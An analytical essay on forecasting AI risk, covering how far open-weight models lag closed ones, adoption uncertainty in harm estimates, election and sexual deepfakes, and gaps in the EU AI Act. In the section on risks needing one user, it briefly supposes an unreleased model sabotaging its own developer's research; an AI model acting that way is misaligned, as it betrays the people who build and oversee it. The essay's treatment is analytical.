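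Followers may be able to catch up faster than the example implies. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, compared with 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and scored only slightly higher. Kimi K2.5 therefore used about one-eleventh of the compute, whereas sixfold annual gains would have reduced the amount needed by a factor of only 2.3 in that time. Distillation, better algorithms or an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative, could explain the difference.

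Most people will never train such a model. They get a capability when a developer publishes a model's weights, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones matters more to them than the cost of training.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well and when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

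Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open-weight model counted as level only when its estimated score was higher.

The gap in scores supports the longer figure. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

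Other researchers have measured how far open-weight models lag on particular skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

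| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Raschka | General ability, five releases since 2024 | 2–6 months |
| AISI | Hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, two models from 2026 | 4–7 months |
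| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | 7 months |

An open-weight model may still need far more hardware than most people own. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), about 70 times as many as the largest models that Epoch AI counted as fitting on a top gaming graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such a card, costing under $2,500, matched the frontier after a lag of 6 to 12 months (text reproduced by Longterm Wiki). It cautioned that the real lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. The measurement is also well over a year old.

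People without the hardware can rent a large open-weight model instead. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Anthropic's closed Opus models.

### Forecasting from the lag

Since mid-2024 the lag in general ability has stayed between about two and six months, even though the models have improved enormously. That is steady enough for a rough forecast. Predicting the lag of each new model on Raschka's list from the average of the earlier ones would have given errors of 59 days for DeepSeek-R1, less than a week for Kimi K3 and 35 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This calculation leaves out Ergo because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of it. Three forecasts are a very small test, and the list covers only selected major releases. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on individual benchmarks, ranged from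 5 to 22 months.

Lags at release also underestimate how long others will take to match today's best model. Suppose closed models score 300 in January and 320 in June, and an open-weight model scores 320 in July. Its lag is one month, but people who wanted an open-weight model as good as January's closed model had to wait six. yaroslavvb (2026) similarly points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind a closed model with the same score, while the best closed model was well ahead of both.

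Hacking was a harder test. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured, four to seven months, did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. Someone who applied the lag anyway would have expected an open-weight equivalent between August and November.

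*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. That would make the forecast about right. But Barry's lag of six to seven months suggests that GLM-5.3 may have fallen slightly short of Mythos Preview, and the analysis was published through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

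### Decisions that could change the lag

Open-weight models will trail the best closed models by a steady lag only if a few companies keep publishing weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. Twelve days later Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, 6.1 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the gap would have been only 2.6 points. These scores are uncertain by several points, but Meta's decision may have affected the gap as much as months of technical progress would.

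Moonshot had a commercial reason to release the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Three days after unveiling the model in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that releasing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers. The company would have less commercial reason to release weights if it acquired more chips or needed more revenue from each user.

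Model weights can also spread against a developer's wishes. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta had begun sharing it with approved researchers. Forecasters could not have predicted that date from trends in training costs.

Governments can lengthen the lag. American export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China. China could also restrict exports of its models. On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier and the best American one was about six months behind, so losing access to new Chinese models could double the lag for American companies, though they would keep any weights they had already downloaded.

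### American companies and Chinese models

The Republican chairmen of two US House committees spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models. They found that the models are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems, according to their report, published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Airbnb had said publicly that it used Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", according to the committee's April announcement of the inquiry.

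IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures from the report. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so a forecaster who tracked the developers' sales would have missed both companies' use of the models.

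A forecaster who followed prices and lags could have expected American companies to adopt cheap models that were a few months behind, but would have found it much harder to predict which ones. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, according to a report on Slashdot, while Airbnb chose Qwen. Base models are a product market like the others, and downloads are extremely concentrated on a few of them.

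Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen fear lock-in, warning that removing Chinese models could take years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. That is a real delay, but it doesn't show that a whole economy would be stuck for years. The case studies also can't establish how common such use is, and the chairmen say that much of it is hard to track.

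Access to a capable model doesn't guarantee use. DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind the frontier, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". This is surely an exaggeration, but they usefully contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. A model may have to reach some threshold of reliability before being close to the frontier leads to much adoption.

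Which AI models criminals will choose is no easier to predict. The House report cites public accounts of an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026 with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. GLM-5.3 was available by then, and a US government agency had identified it as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, so someone forecasting from capability alone would probably have picked the wrong model.

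### Smooth trends and sudden jumps

Some researchers think AI capabilities progress regularly enough to forecast by extending a straight line. Their best evidence is the steady rise of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Others stress that a single release can suddenly change what AI can do, as Mythos Preview did for hacking.

According to Epoch AI, progress sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Extending the old trend for two years from then would have given a forecast 14 points too low, almost a full year of progress at the new rate. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method for detecting such changes usually took two or three months to identify a doubling in speed, and it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change.

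A single release can also depart from the trend. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, more than the earlier trend predicted. Adding 14 points a year to the 159 that GPT-5.5 Pro scored in April gives about 167. An error of 7 points is modest in a two-year forecast, where the trend adds 28 points, but it is twice the 3.5 points the trend adds in three months.

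The view that capabilities improve steadily is therefore more useful for long-range forecasts of general ability, and the view that they improve in jumps is more useful for forecasts of the next few months or of a single skill. An index that averages dozens of tests hides a sudden gain in one of them, and people worried about hacking care about a sudden gain in hacking ability rather than the average.

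The spread of capabilities has been easier to forecast than the success of products. On Raschka's list, which covers more than two years, the longest lag before an open-weight model caught up is less than three times the shortest, while Codex's share of developers grew fivefold in about six months. If the same range of lags holds, an open-weight model should match Claude Fable 5.2 between about mid-January and early May 2027. But a policy change by the Chinese government or Moonshot could delay that, even if training such a model became no more expensive.

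## What the limits mean for estimates of AI risk

Forecasters can roughly predict when open-weight models will match today's best closed ones, but not which products people will use. Many estimates of AI risk need both kinds of forecast, because the harm depends on what a model can do and how many people use it.

### The parts of a risk estimate

For harm spread across many users, a simple estimate for one year is

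expected harm = C × N × r × h.

Here C is the probability that the application can do the harmful thing. N is the number of users, or of deployments if the system runs unattended. The rate r is the number of harmful events per user, and h is the average harm per event.

Suppose a voice-cloning app is certain to work, one user in 10,000 commits a fraud with it each year, and each fraud costs the victim $5,000. Each user then causes an average of $0.50 of harm a year, so a million users would cause $500,000 a year.

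A developer can learn about C by testing the app, and about r and h from similar crimes. Before launch, N is a forecast of one product's success. Suppose the forecaster's median is 1 million users, with a 90% chance of between 50,000 and 20 million, and a lognormal distribution. About 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm of N is

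σ = ln(20) / 1.645 = 1.82.

The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which here gives about 5.25 million users. The expected harm is therefore $2.6 million a year, about five times the estimate from the median. The 5% of outcomes in which the app passes 20 million users account for 57% of the expected harm.

Early data can reduce this problem. If a few months of adoption figures narrow the range to a factor of three either way, σ falls to 0.67 and the mean is only 1.25 times the median, so an analyst who used the median would underestimate the mean by a fifth.

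The other factors are uncertain too. If r could be wrong by a factor of 10 either way and h by a factor of 5, and the errors are independent, the 90% range for total harm extends a factor of 61 either way. Adoption (N) is the largest single source of uncertainty in this example, but knowing it exactly would still only narrow the range to a factor of 17 either way.

But the errors may not be independent. Suppose the app is equally likely to attract 1 million or 10 million users. If its maker can afford better safeguards when the app is popular, the fraud rate r might be 1 in 1,000 at the smaller size and 1 in 10,000 at the larger. There would be 1,000 frauds either way, so the adoption forecast wouldn't matter. If popularity instead attracts criminals and the rates are reversed, there would be 100 frauds at the smaller size and 10,000 at the larger.

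### Yes-or-no forecasts and the size of the harm

Forecasting tournaments often ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether an app will pass 20 million users. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things they call 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. For example, someone who gave each of 100 apps a 5% chance of passing 20 million users would be perfectly calibrated if five of them did.

But those five would average about 60 million users each. An analyst who multiplied the probability by the threshold would expect such successes to contribute 1 million users per app (5% of 20 million), when the true figure is 3 million. The analyst would therefore miss two-thirds of the harm from the biggest successes, even with faultless forecasts.

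In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) argues that multiplying a high threshold of harm by the probability of passing it can underestimate the expected harm from outcomes above that threshold. If harm has a Pareto tail with exponent α, this expected harm is α/(α − 1) times that product, or 6 times when α is 1.2. For thin-tailed quantities, the ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises, so the error is small at high thresholds. Taleb also objects to forecasts of a "collapse" or a "disaster", because heavy-tailed harms have no typical size that these words could describe.

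The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, rejects the criticism. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say in *False Dichotomy Alert*, their reply to a related paper by Taleb, that they never set out to measure extreme risks. American intelligence agencies had sponsored their tournaments to improve analysts' judgments about the near future, and chose questions about events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting team's Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of probabilities, were 25% to 70% lower than those of the groups it competed against.

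Tetlock and colleagues also argue that people who worry about extreme risks need probabilities, because otherwise anyone with a vivid enough story could block a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. In their illustrative figures, superforecasters who caught half of all real threats would raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. They concede that this advantage probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly.

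In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) deny that the two approaches complement each other. They ask what difference it would make to put the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea at 17% instead of 15%. Tetlock and colleagues offer a better example for their side, in which a president in the autumn of 2019 raises the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. That change could justify a great deal of preparation even if nobody knew how many people the pandemic would kill.

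Taleb is right about the arithmetic, but forecasters can address the problem by giving a whole distribution of outcomes, as Tetlock and colleagues suggest. Thirteen yes-or-no questions about the number of users, with thresholds doubling from 1 million to about 4 billion, would be enough to estimate the mean to within roughly a factor of two. The world's population limits how far the number can exceed the highest threshold.

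This remedy is weakest at the highest thresholds, where it needs accurate small probabilities. In the example, the app has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 million users, and such outcomes contribute 1.3 million to the mean. A forecaster who said 2% would raise that contribution to 4.4 million, assuming the same average size. Showing that 2% was wrong would require results from hundreds of similar apps.

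### Two early lists of possible misuse

Past forecasts of misuse help show which part of a risk estimate people tend to get wrong. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues looked about five years ahead. Their scenarios included fabricated videos of state leaders, phishing messages that software tailors to each victim, programs that find and exploit new security flaws, and a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb.

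The 26 authors said their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that people would invent other malicious uses. They gave no probabilities or numbers of attacks, so nobody can score the scenarios as a forecast of harm, though it is easier to check whether AI can do what they describe.

Brundage and colleagues already distinguished what was possible from what criminals were doing. Researchers had built a system that wrote tailored phishing tweets and got many people to click, but Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In a survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents expected such attacks within a year.

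The report was broadly right about where AI hacking was heading. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on its own, came out more than eight years later. The report had warned that AI might not outperform human hackers for some time, so the delay counts little against its forecast.

In February 2019, the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London helped run a workshop that ranked possible crimes involving AI. Its 31 participants came from universities, government, the police and business. They compared the crimes by harm, profit to the criminal, feasibility and how hard they would be to stop. Audio and video impersonation ranked highest, and the other five crimes in the top group included tailored phishing, AI-written fake news and the use of driverless vehicles as weapons.

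The participants looked as far as 15 years ahead, so it's too early to fully judge their ranking. A ranking also doesn't show how many crimes to expect. The order would be the same whether impersonation caused 100 times as much harm as the next crime on the list or only 1% more.

Forged art and music came last. The participants doubted that AI could produce a painting good enough for an auction house. But the fraudulent streams of AI-generated tracks on Deezer suggest that fake music can make money without fooling an expert, because the fraudsters faked the listeners too. The participants had pictured a criminal selling works under a false name, so they underestimated this use of AI more than they underestimated its capabilities.

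### Deepfakes in elections

The biggest test of fears about fake political videos came in 2024, when many countries held elections. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying them.

The capability to deceive voters with a cloned voice already existed. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. According to PolitiFact, the man who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the scheme.

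Few uses of AI deepfakes were recorded in the 2024 elections. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines every case that WIRED magazine had collected from that year's elections worldwide. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive. For example, candidates used AI to translate speeches, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution. A separate list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries.

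Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. In one American collection, misinformation that used simpler methods, such as slowing down a video, was seven times as common as AI-generated content. Kapoor and Narayanan were judging their own forecast, since they had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation. These databases also contain only cases that someone noticed, but even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be far smaller than people had feared.

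Researchers disagree about why the forecasts were wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan think that making false content was never the hard part, since its makers still have to reach people who want to believe it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) puts more weight on the legal and reputational risks to the makers. It found that influencers and political consultants kept their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit those risks. Under either explanation, the technology could already do what people feared, and the forecasts were wrong mainly about uptake and effect.

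Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 American midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That implies they spent about $60,000 in 2024. A forecaster who had concluded from 2024 spending that campaigns had little interest in AI ads would have been wrong by more than any forecast of an AI product in JetBrains' surveys.

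Spending on AI-generated political ads does not measure how much they deceive voters. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI by mid-October. Some of those ads may have used AI only for a background image. However, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study that found more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no notice that they used AI.

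AI-generated political ads still seem to have had little effect on voters. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the AI ads, and Republicans lost heavily. This is weak evidence, since Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes and Republicans might have lost by more without their ads. If the effect was small, even a perfect forecast of spending would have produced a bad forecast of harm, because each ad did far less harm than people had feared.

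### Sexual deepfakes

Fake sexual images are almost the reverse case, because the use was already visible when experts drew up their lists. Face-swapped pornographic videos began appearing on Reddit in large numbers in late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were still writing. They mention the videos, but mainly as an early sign that people would no longer be able to trust what they see. None of their scenarios is about sexual images made without the consent of the people shown.

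Nobody needed to forecast the capability or imagine the use here, but Brundage and colleagues missed that this use was a serious harm in its own right. They did notice that Reddit and other sites cracked down after media coverage and probably slowed the spread at least somewhat.

The 2019 workshop shows how experts could overlook such a harm. Its participants tended to rank crimes against single individuals below crimes that one offender could commit on a large scale. They ranked AI-assisted stalking near the bottom, for instance, even though the organisers considered it extremely damaging to victims. But a crime can also become widespread because many people commit it. If 100,000 people each use an app to make sexual images of one classmate or colleague, there are as many victims as if one person had targeted 100,000.

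The risk therefore depends heavily on adoption. An app that anyone can use raises N, even if each user does no more harm than a skilled video editor could have done before. Anonymous users may also have less to fear than a political consultant, who has a reputation and clients to lose. This could help explain why a use that drew less attention from experts spread more readily.

Kapoor and Narayanan name non-consensual images and child sexual abuse material as real dangers of AI, separate from political misinformation, but they do not count cases. The comparison with elections therefore shows that experts focused on the wrong use, but not how misplaced their focus was.

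### Risks that need only one user

Some of the worst risks don't depend on how widely AI is adopted. A group that wants to build a biological weapon needs one sufficiently capable model, regardless of how many other people use it. Brundage and colleagues thought some of the most worrying attacks might come from individuals and small groups with very unusual aims. A model could also do serious damage before its release, for example by sabotaging the research of the company that built it.

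These examples differ in how much they depend on adoption.

| Risk | What an estimate depends on | Does it need an adoption forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| A security flaw in one coding agent | That agent's share of developers | Yes, for a single product |
| Emotional dependence on AI companions | Total time people spend with them | Yes, for the category |
| Fraud with cloned voices | How many criminals have a good enough tool | Partly |
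| A biological attack by a small group | Whether a willing group has a capable model | Hardly |
| Sabotage by an unreleased model | Its abilities, behaviour and access inside the company | No |

This is a strong objection to the claim that risk estimates depend on forecasts of which applications will spread. If most of the expected harm from AI comes from the last two rows, the unpredictability of markets matters little. Narayanan and Kapoor would attribute more of the harm to the upper rows because they think risks arise mainly from deployment. We can't resolve that disagreement with the evidence from songs, films and apps.

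The number of people with access can still matter when one attacker is enough. If n people could carry out an attack and each has an independent probability p of trying and succeeding, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one event is about 10% when n is 1,000 people and 63% when n is 10,000. The value of n depends on how far the capability has spread, not on which products are popular, so forecasts of how capabilities spread are more useful for this kind of risk than forecasts of adoption.

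Adoption also has some indirect effect on risk, because revenue from popular products pays for training the next model. If AI companies earn twice what forecasters expected, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner. Estimating this effect requires a forecast of total revenue, but not of which chatbot will be most popular.

These risks are hard to estimate even though they don't depend on unpredictable markets. In the survey that AI Digest opened at the end of 2024, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025. OpenAI raised the rating that year. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so this result doesn't prove the forecast was bad. But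 the reasoning behind it was partly wrong, because it underestimated what the models could do.

Forecasters can compare thousands of apps to see how often one takes off, but they have no comparable sample of disasters caused by unreleased models in laboratories. Estimates of the probability of these one-off catastrophes are therefore largely judgment, and Tetlock and colleagues' concession about rare events fully applies to them.

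### Estimating risk when adoption is uncertain

An analyst can avoid forecasting adoption by making a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of what will happen if a stated condition holds. For the voice-cloning app, the forecast might be that if the app had 10 million users, they would commit about 1,000 frauds a year with it. A small trial can test the rate behind that forecast, whether or not the app becomes popular.

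A company can also use a conditional forecast to decide when to act. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and prevents half of the frauds, saving $0.25 per user. It pays for itself above 8 million users. The company doesn't have to predict whether the app will reach that number, as long as it tracks how many users the app has.

A set of conditional forecasts isn't enough to decide which risks should get the most money today, because that depends on how likely each condition is. The rate of misuse may also change as an app grows. The first 10,000 users are often enthusiasts, and a trial with them may be a poor predictor of what 10 million people will do.

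Scenarios with ranges show several levels of adoption side by side. At 50,000, 1 million and 20 million users, the app would cause $25,000, $500,000 and $10 million of harm a year. Many people would treat the middle figure as the forecast and the others as extremes. These three scenarios also leave out the 5% of outcomes that contribute most of the expected harm, so the analyst should add a fourth at 60 million users, with $30 million of harm a year. Even then, scenarios cover only the uses someone has thought of. A list with four levels of adoption for political deepfakes and none for sexual ones would look thorough but omit an important use.

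Updating on early data is the most effective of these methods when there is time for it. If the company in the example paid for its safeguard at launch, the safeguard would cost an average of $0.7 million a year more than it saved by preventing fraud. If the company waited to install it until the app passed 8 million users, the safeguard would save an average of $0.7 million a year more than it cost. The company has only a 13% chance of needing the safeguard, but in those cases it prevents a lot of harm.

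The midterm ads show how much early data can help. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reported that total on 4 September, and the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reported $137 million six weeks later. A September forecast that spending would stop at $80 million would have been too low by a factor of 2.3, compared with a factor of 3,000 for a forecast based on the previous election. The comparison is rough because the September count was a minimum and the final figure may come from a different method.

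Waiting for data is risky. The calculation for the safeguard assumes that the company can install it at once. If installation takes six months and the number of users doubles every three months, the app will have 32 million users by the time the safeguard works. Harm also takes longer to measure than use, since victims may take months to report a fraud or never report it. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on AI's real-world effects, which would shorten that delay for common harms. For a biological attack or a laboratory disaster, the first clear data point could be the catastrophe itself, so precautions have to be based on tests of what the model can do and judgments about who might misuse it.

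## Laws and policies that depend on anticipating how AI will be used

Laws take years to pass and to change, so governments can't revise them whenever new adoption figures arrive, as an analyst can revise a risk estimate. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described the resulting problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people have organised their work and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers call this the *Collingridge dilemma*.

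Cumulative advantage makes the dilemma worse, because the early choices that make an outcome predictable also make it hard to change. Suppose a regulator who wants less red in the Pólya urn has one chance to add ten blue balls, and 80% of the draws before then have been red.

| Draws so far | R² of the best forecast | Red's expected final share, before and after adding ten blue balls |
|---|---|---|
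| 0 | 0 | 50% → 8% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 75% → 41% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 79% → 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 80% → 79% |

After ten draws, the regulator can already forecast the result well and can still cut red's share nearly in half. After 100 draws, the forecast is almost perfect, but the regulator can hardly change the result. So a regulator has only a short period in which to act both knowledgeably and effectively.

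Late intervention is harder in Arthur's model of competing technologies. With the numbers used earlier, someone who prefers B needs a subsidy worth half a point to choose it when A leads by ten adopters, and one worth 90.5 points when A leads by 100.

Few AI products have become entrenched like this, and even the leading coding agents and models can lose their lead within months. The spread of a capability is harder to reverse, because nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. It is also harder to take away a kind of use that millions of people rely on. Legislators therefore have more reason to worry about failing to anticipate a kind of use than about failing to anticipate which company will lead it.

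### The EU's lists of uses

The EU AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, is a good test of whether legislators can list the important uses in advance. *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Gross, 2021), a presentation for the European Commission, gave social scoring as an example of a prohibited use and recruitment as an example of a high-risk one. Bots that might pass for people only had to meet transparency rules, and most other uses faced no restrictions.

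Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work and have them assessed before sale. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices. Annex III lists other specific high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, in each of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

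Most of these uses involve an organisation making a decision about someone, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. But much of the growth since 2021 has come from people using chatbots for themselves. Most ChatGPT messages ask for practical guidance, information or writing, and Annex III lists none of these. The list is meant to cover dangerous uses, so an omission shows a failure of foresight only if the omitted use became both common and harmful.

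### What the 2021 draft missed

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) proposed rules for AI applications but not for the models they are built on. It therefore had no good way to deal with a single model that could serve thousands of applications, even though OpenAI had begun selling access to such a model, GPT-3, the year before. Uuk writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, pointed out this gap in August 2021. Uuk is the institute's head of European policy and helped shape the rules that followed, so he has an interest in presenting them as a success.

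The negotiators first responded by exempting such systems. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) describes a text from that November that would exclude general-purpose AI from the law unless someone combined it with a high-risk application. One early reader objected in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* that companies could then avoid checks on the systems that most needed them.

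A year later the member states had changed their minds. According to the Council of the EU, their governments agreed a joint position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* notes that this position included provisions on general-purpose AI. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT only six days earlier, so the negotiators must have drafted most of the text before they knew how popular ChatGPT would be.

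Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's success caught legislators by surprise. They consider the European Parliament's text of June 2023 the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI. Negotiators reached a compromise that December, after 36 hours of continuous talks.

Under the final rules, makers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Makers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, five years after the institute's warning.

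The omission caused little of that delay. The duties for high-risk uses were in the draft from the beginning, yet they were not due until August 2026 and have since been postponed further. Uuk is therefore right that the legislators adapted, but they were also lucky that ChatGPT took off while they could still change the text. If it had taken off two years later, they would have had to amend a finished law.

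When the EU's AI Act passed in 2024, it did not ban systems that make sexual deepfakes, even though face-swapped pornography had been spreading on Reddit since late 2017. The 2021 draft had transparency rules for AI-generated content, but a label does little for someone whose classmates are sharing a fake nude image of them. The omission delayed the ban by 22 months, from February 2025, when the Act's original prohibitions began to apply, to 2 December 2026.

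The draft treated companion chatbots, which were already popular in China, like any other bot. Five years later, the Act still has no specific rules for them.

### How quickly the lists can change

The Commission can add a high-risk use to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the use is at least as risky as those already listed. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the lists, explains that one criterion is how widely people are likely to use the system, so even correcting the list involves forecasting adoption. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object to an addition, or six if either asks for more time. A new area or a new prohibition requires an ordinary law.

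This restriction matters for AI companions because none of the eight areas in Annex III is about emotional support. The European Commission found that most self-help chatbots do not fit any use listed there. Some companions may fall under other parts of the Act, for example if they manipulate users in harmful ways or try to recognise their emotions. The Commission chose to monitor the rest and collect more evidence. It doesn't have to review the eight areas until August 2028, although it could propose a change sooner.

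The review's information was also about a year old by the time it was published. The Commission consulted member states in May and June 2025 and examined incidents reported up to 31 May 2025, but published its findings in May 2026. Between the consultation and publication, OpenAI launched its Sora video app and announced that it would shut the app down.

At the May 2025 meeting on prohibited practices, most EU member states saw no need for changes, saying that the prohibitions had applied for only a few months and that there was little experience with them. Incident records were more useful. Of 3,791 incidents since January 2024, the Commission selected about 30% for closer study, and roughly two-thirds of those involved practices that were prohibited or might deserve to be. Sexual deepfakes stood out as a gap because the existing bans on manipulation did not cover them. A system that makes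 a fake image of someone does not manipulate that person into doing anything.

The incidents came mostly from news reports around the world, so they can't show how common each harm is in Europe. But they were a better way to find a gap in the law than asking governments whether they had noticed one.

The ban came instead through a package of amendments to simplify the Act, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. France and Spain wanted to add a ban on sexual deepfakes, but Agence Europe's *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act* reported that a draft of the member states' position left it out. By 17 April 2026, a month before the Commission published its review, the Council of the EU (2026) had put new prohibitions on the agenda for negotiations with the Parliament.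 The ban took effect less than eight months later. It would probably have taken longer without a suitable bill already under negotiation.

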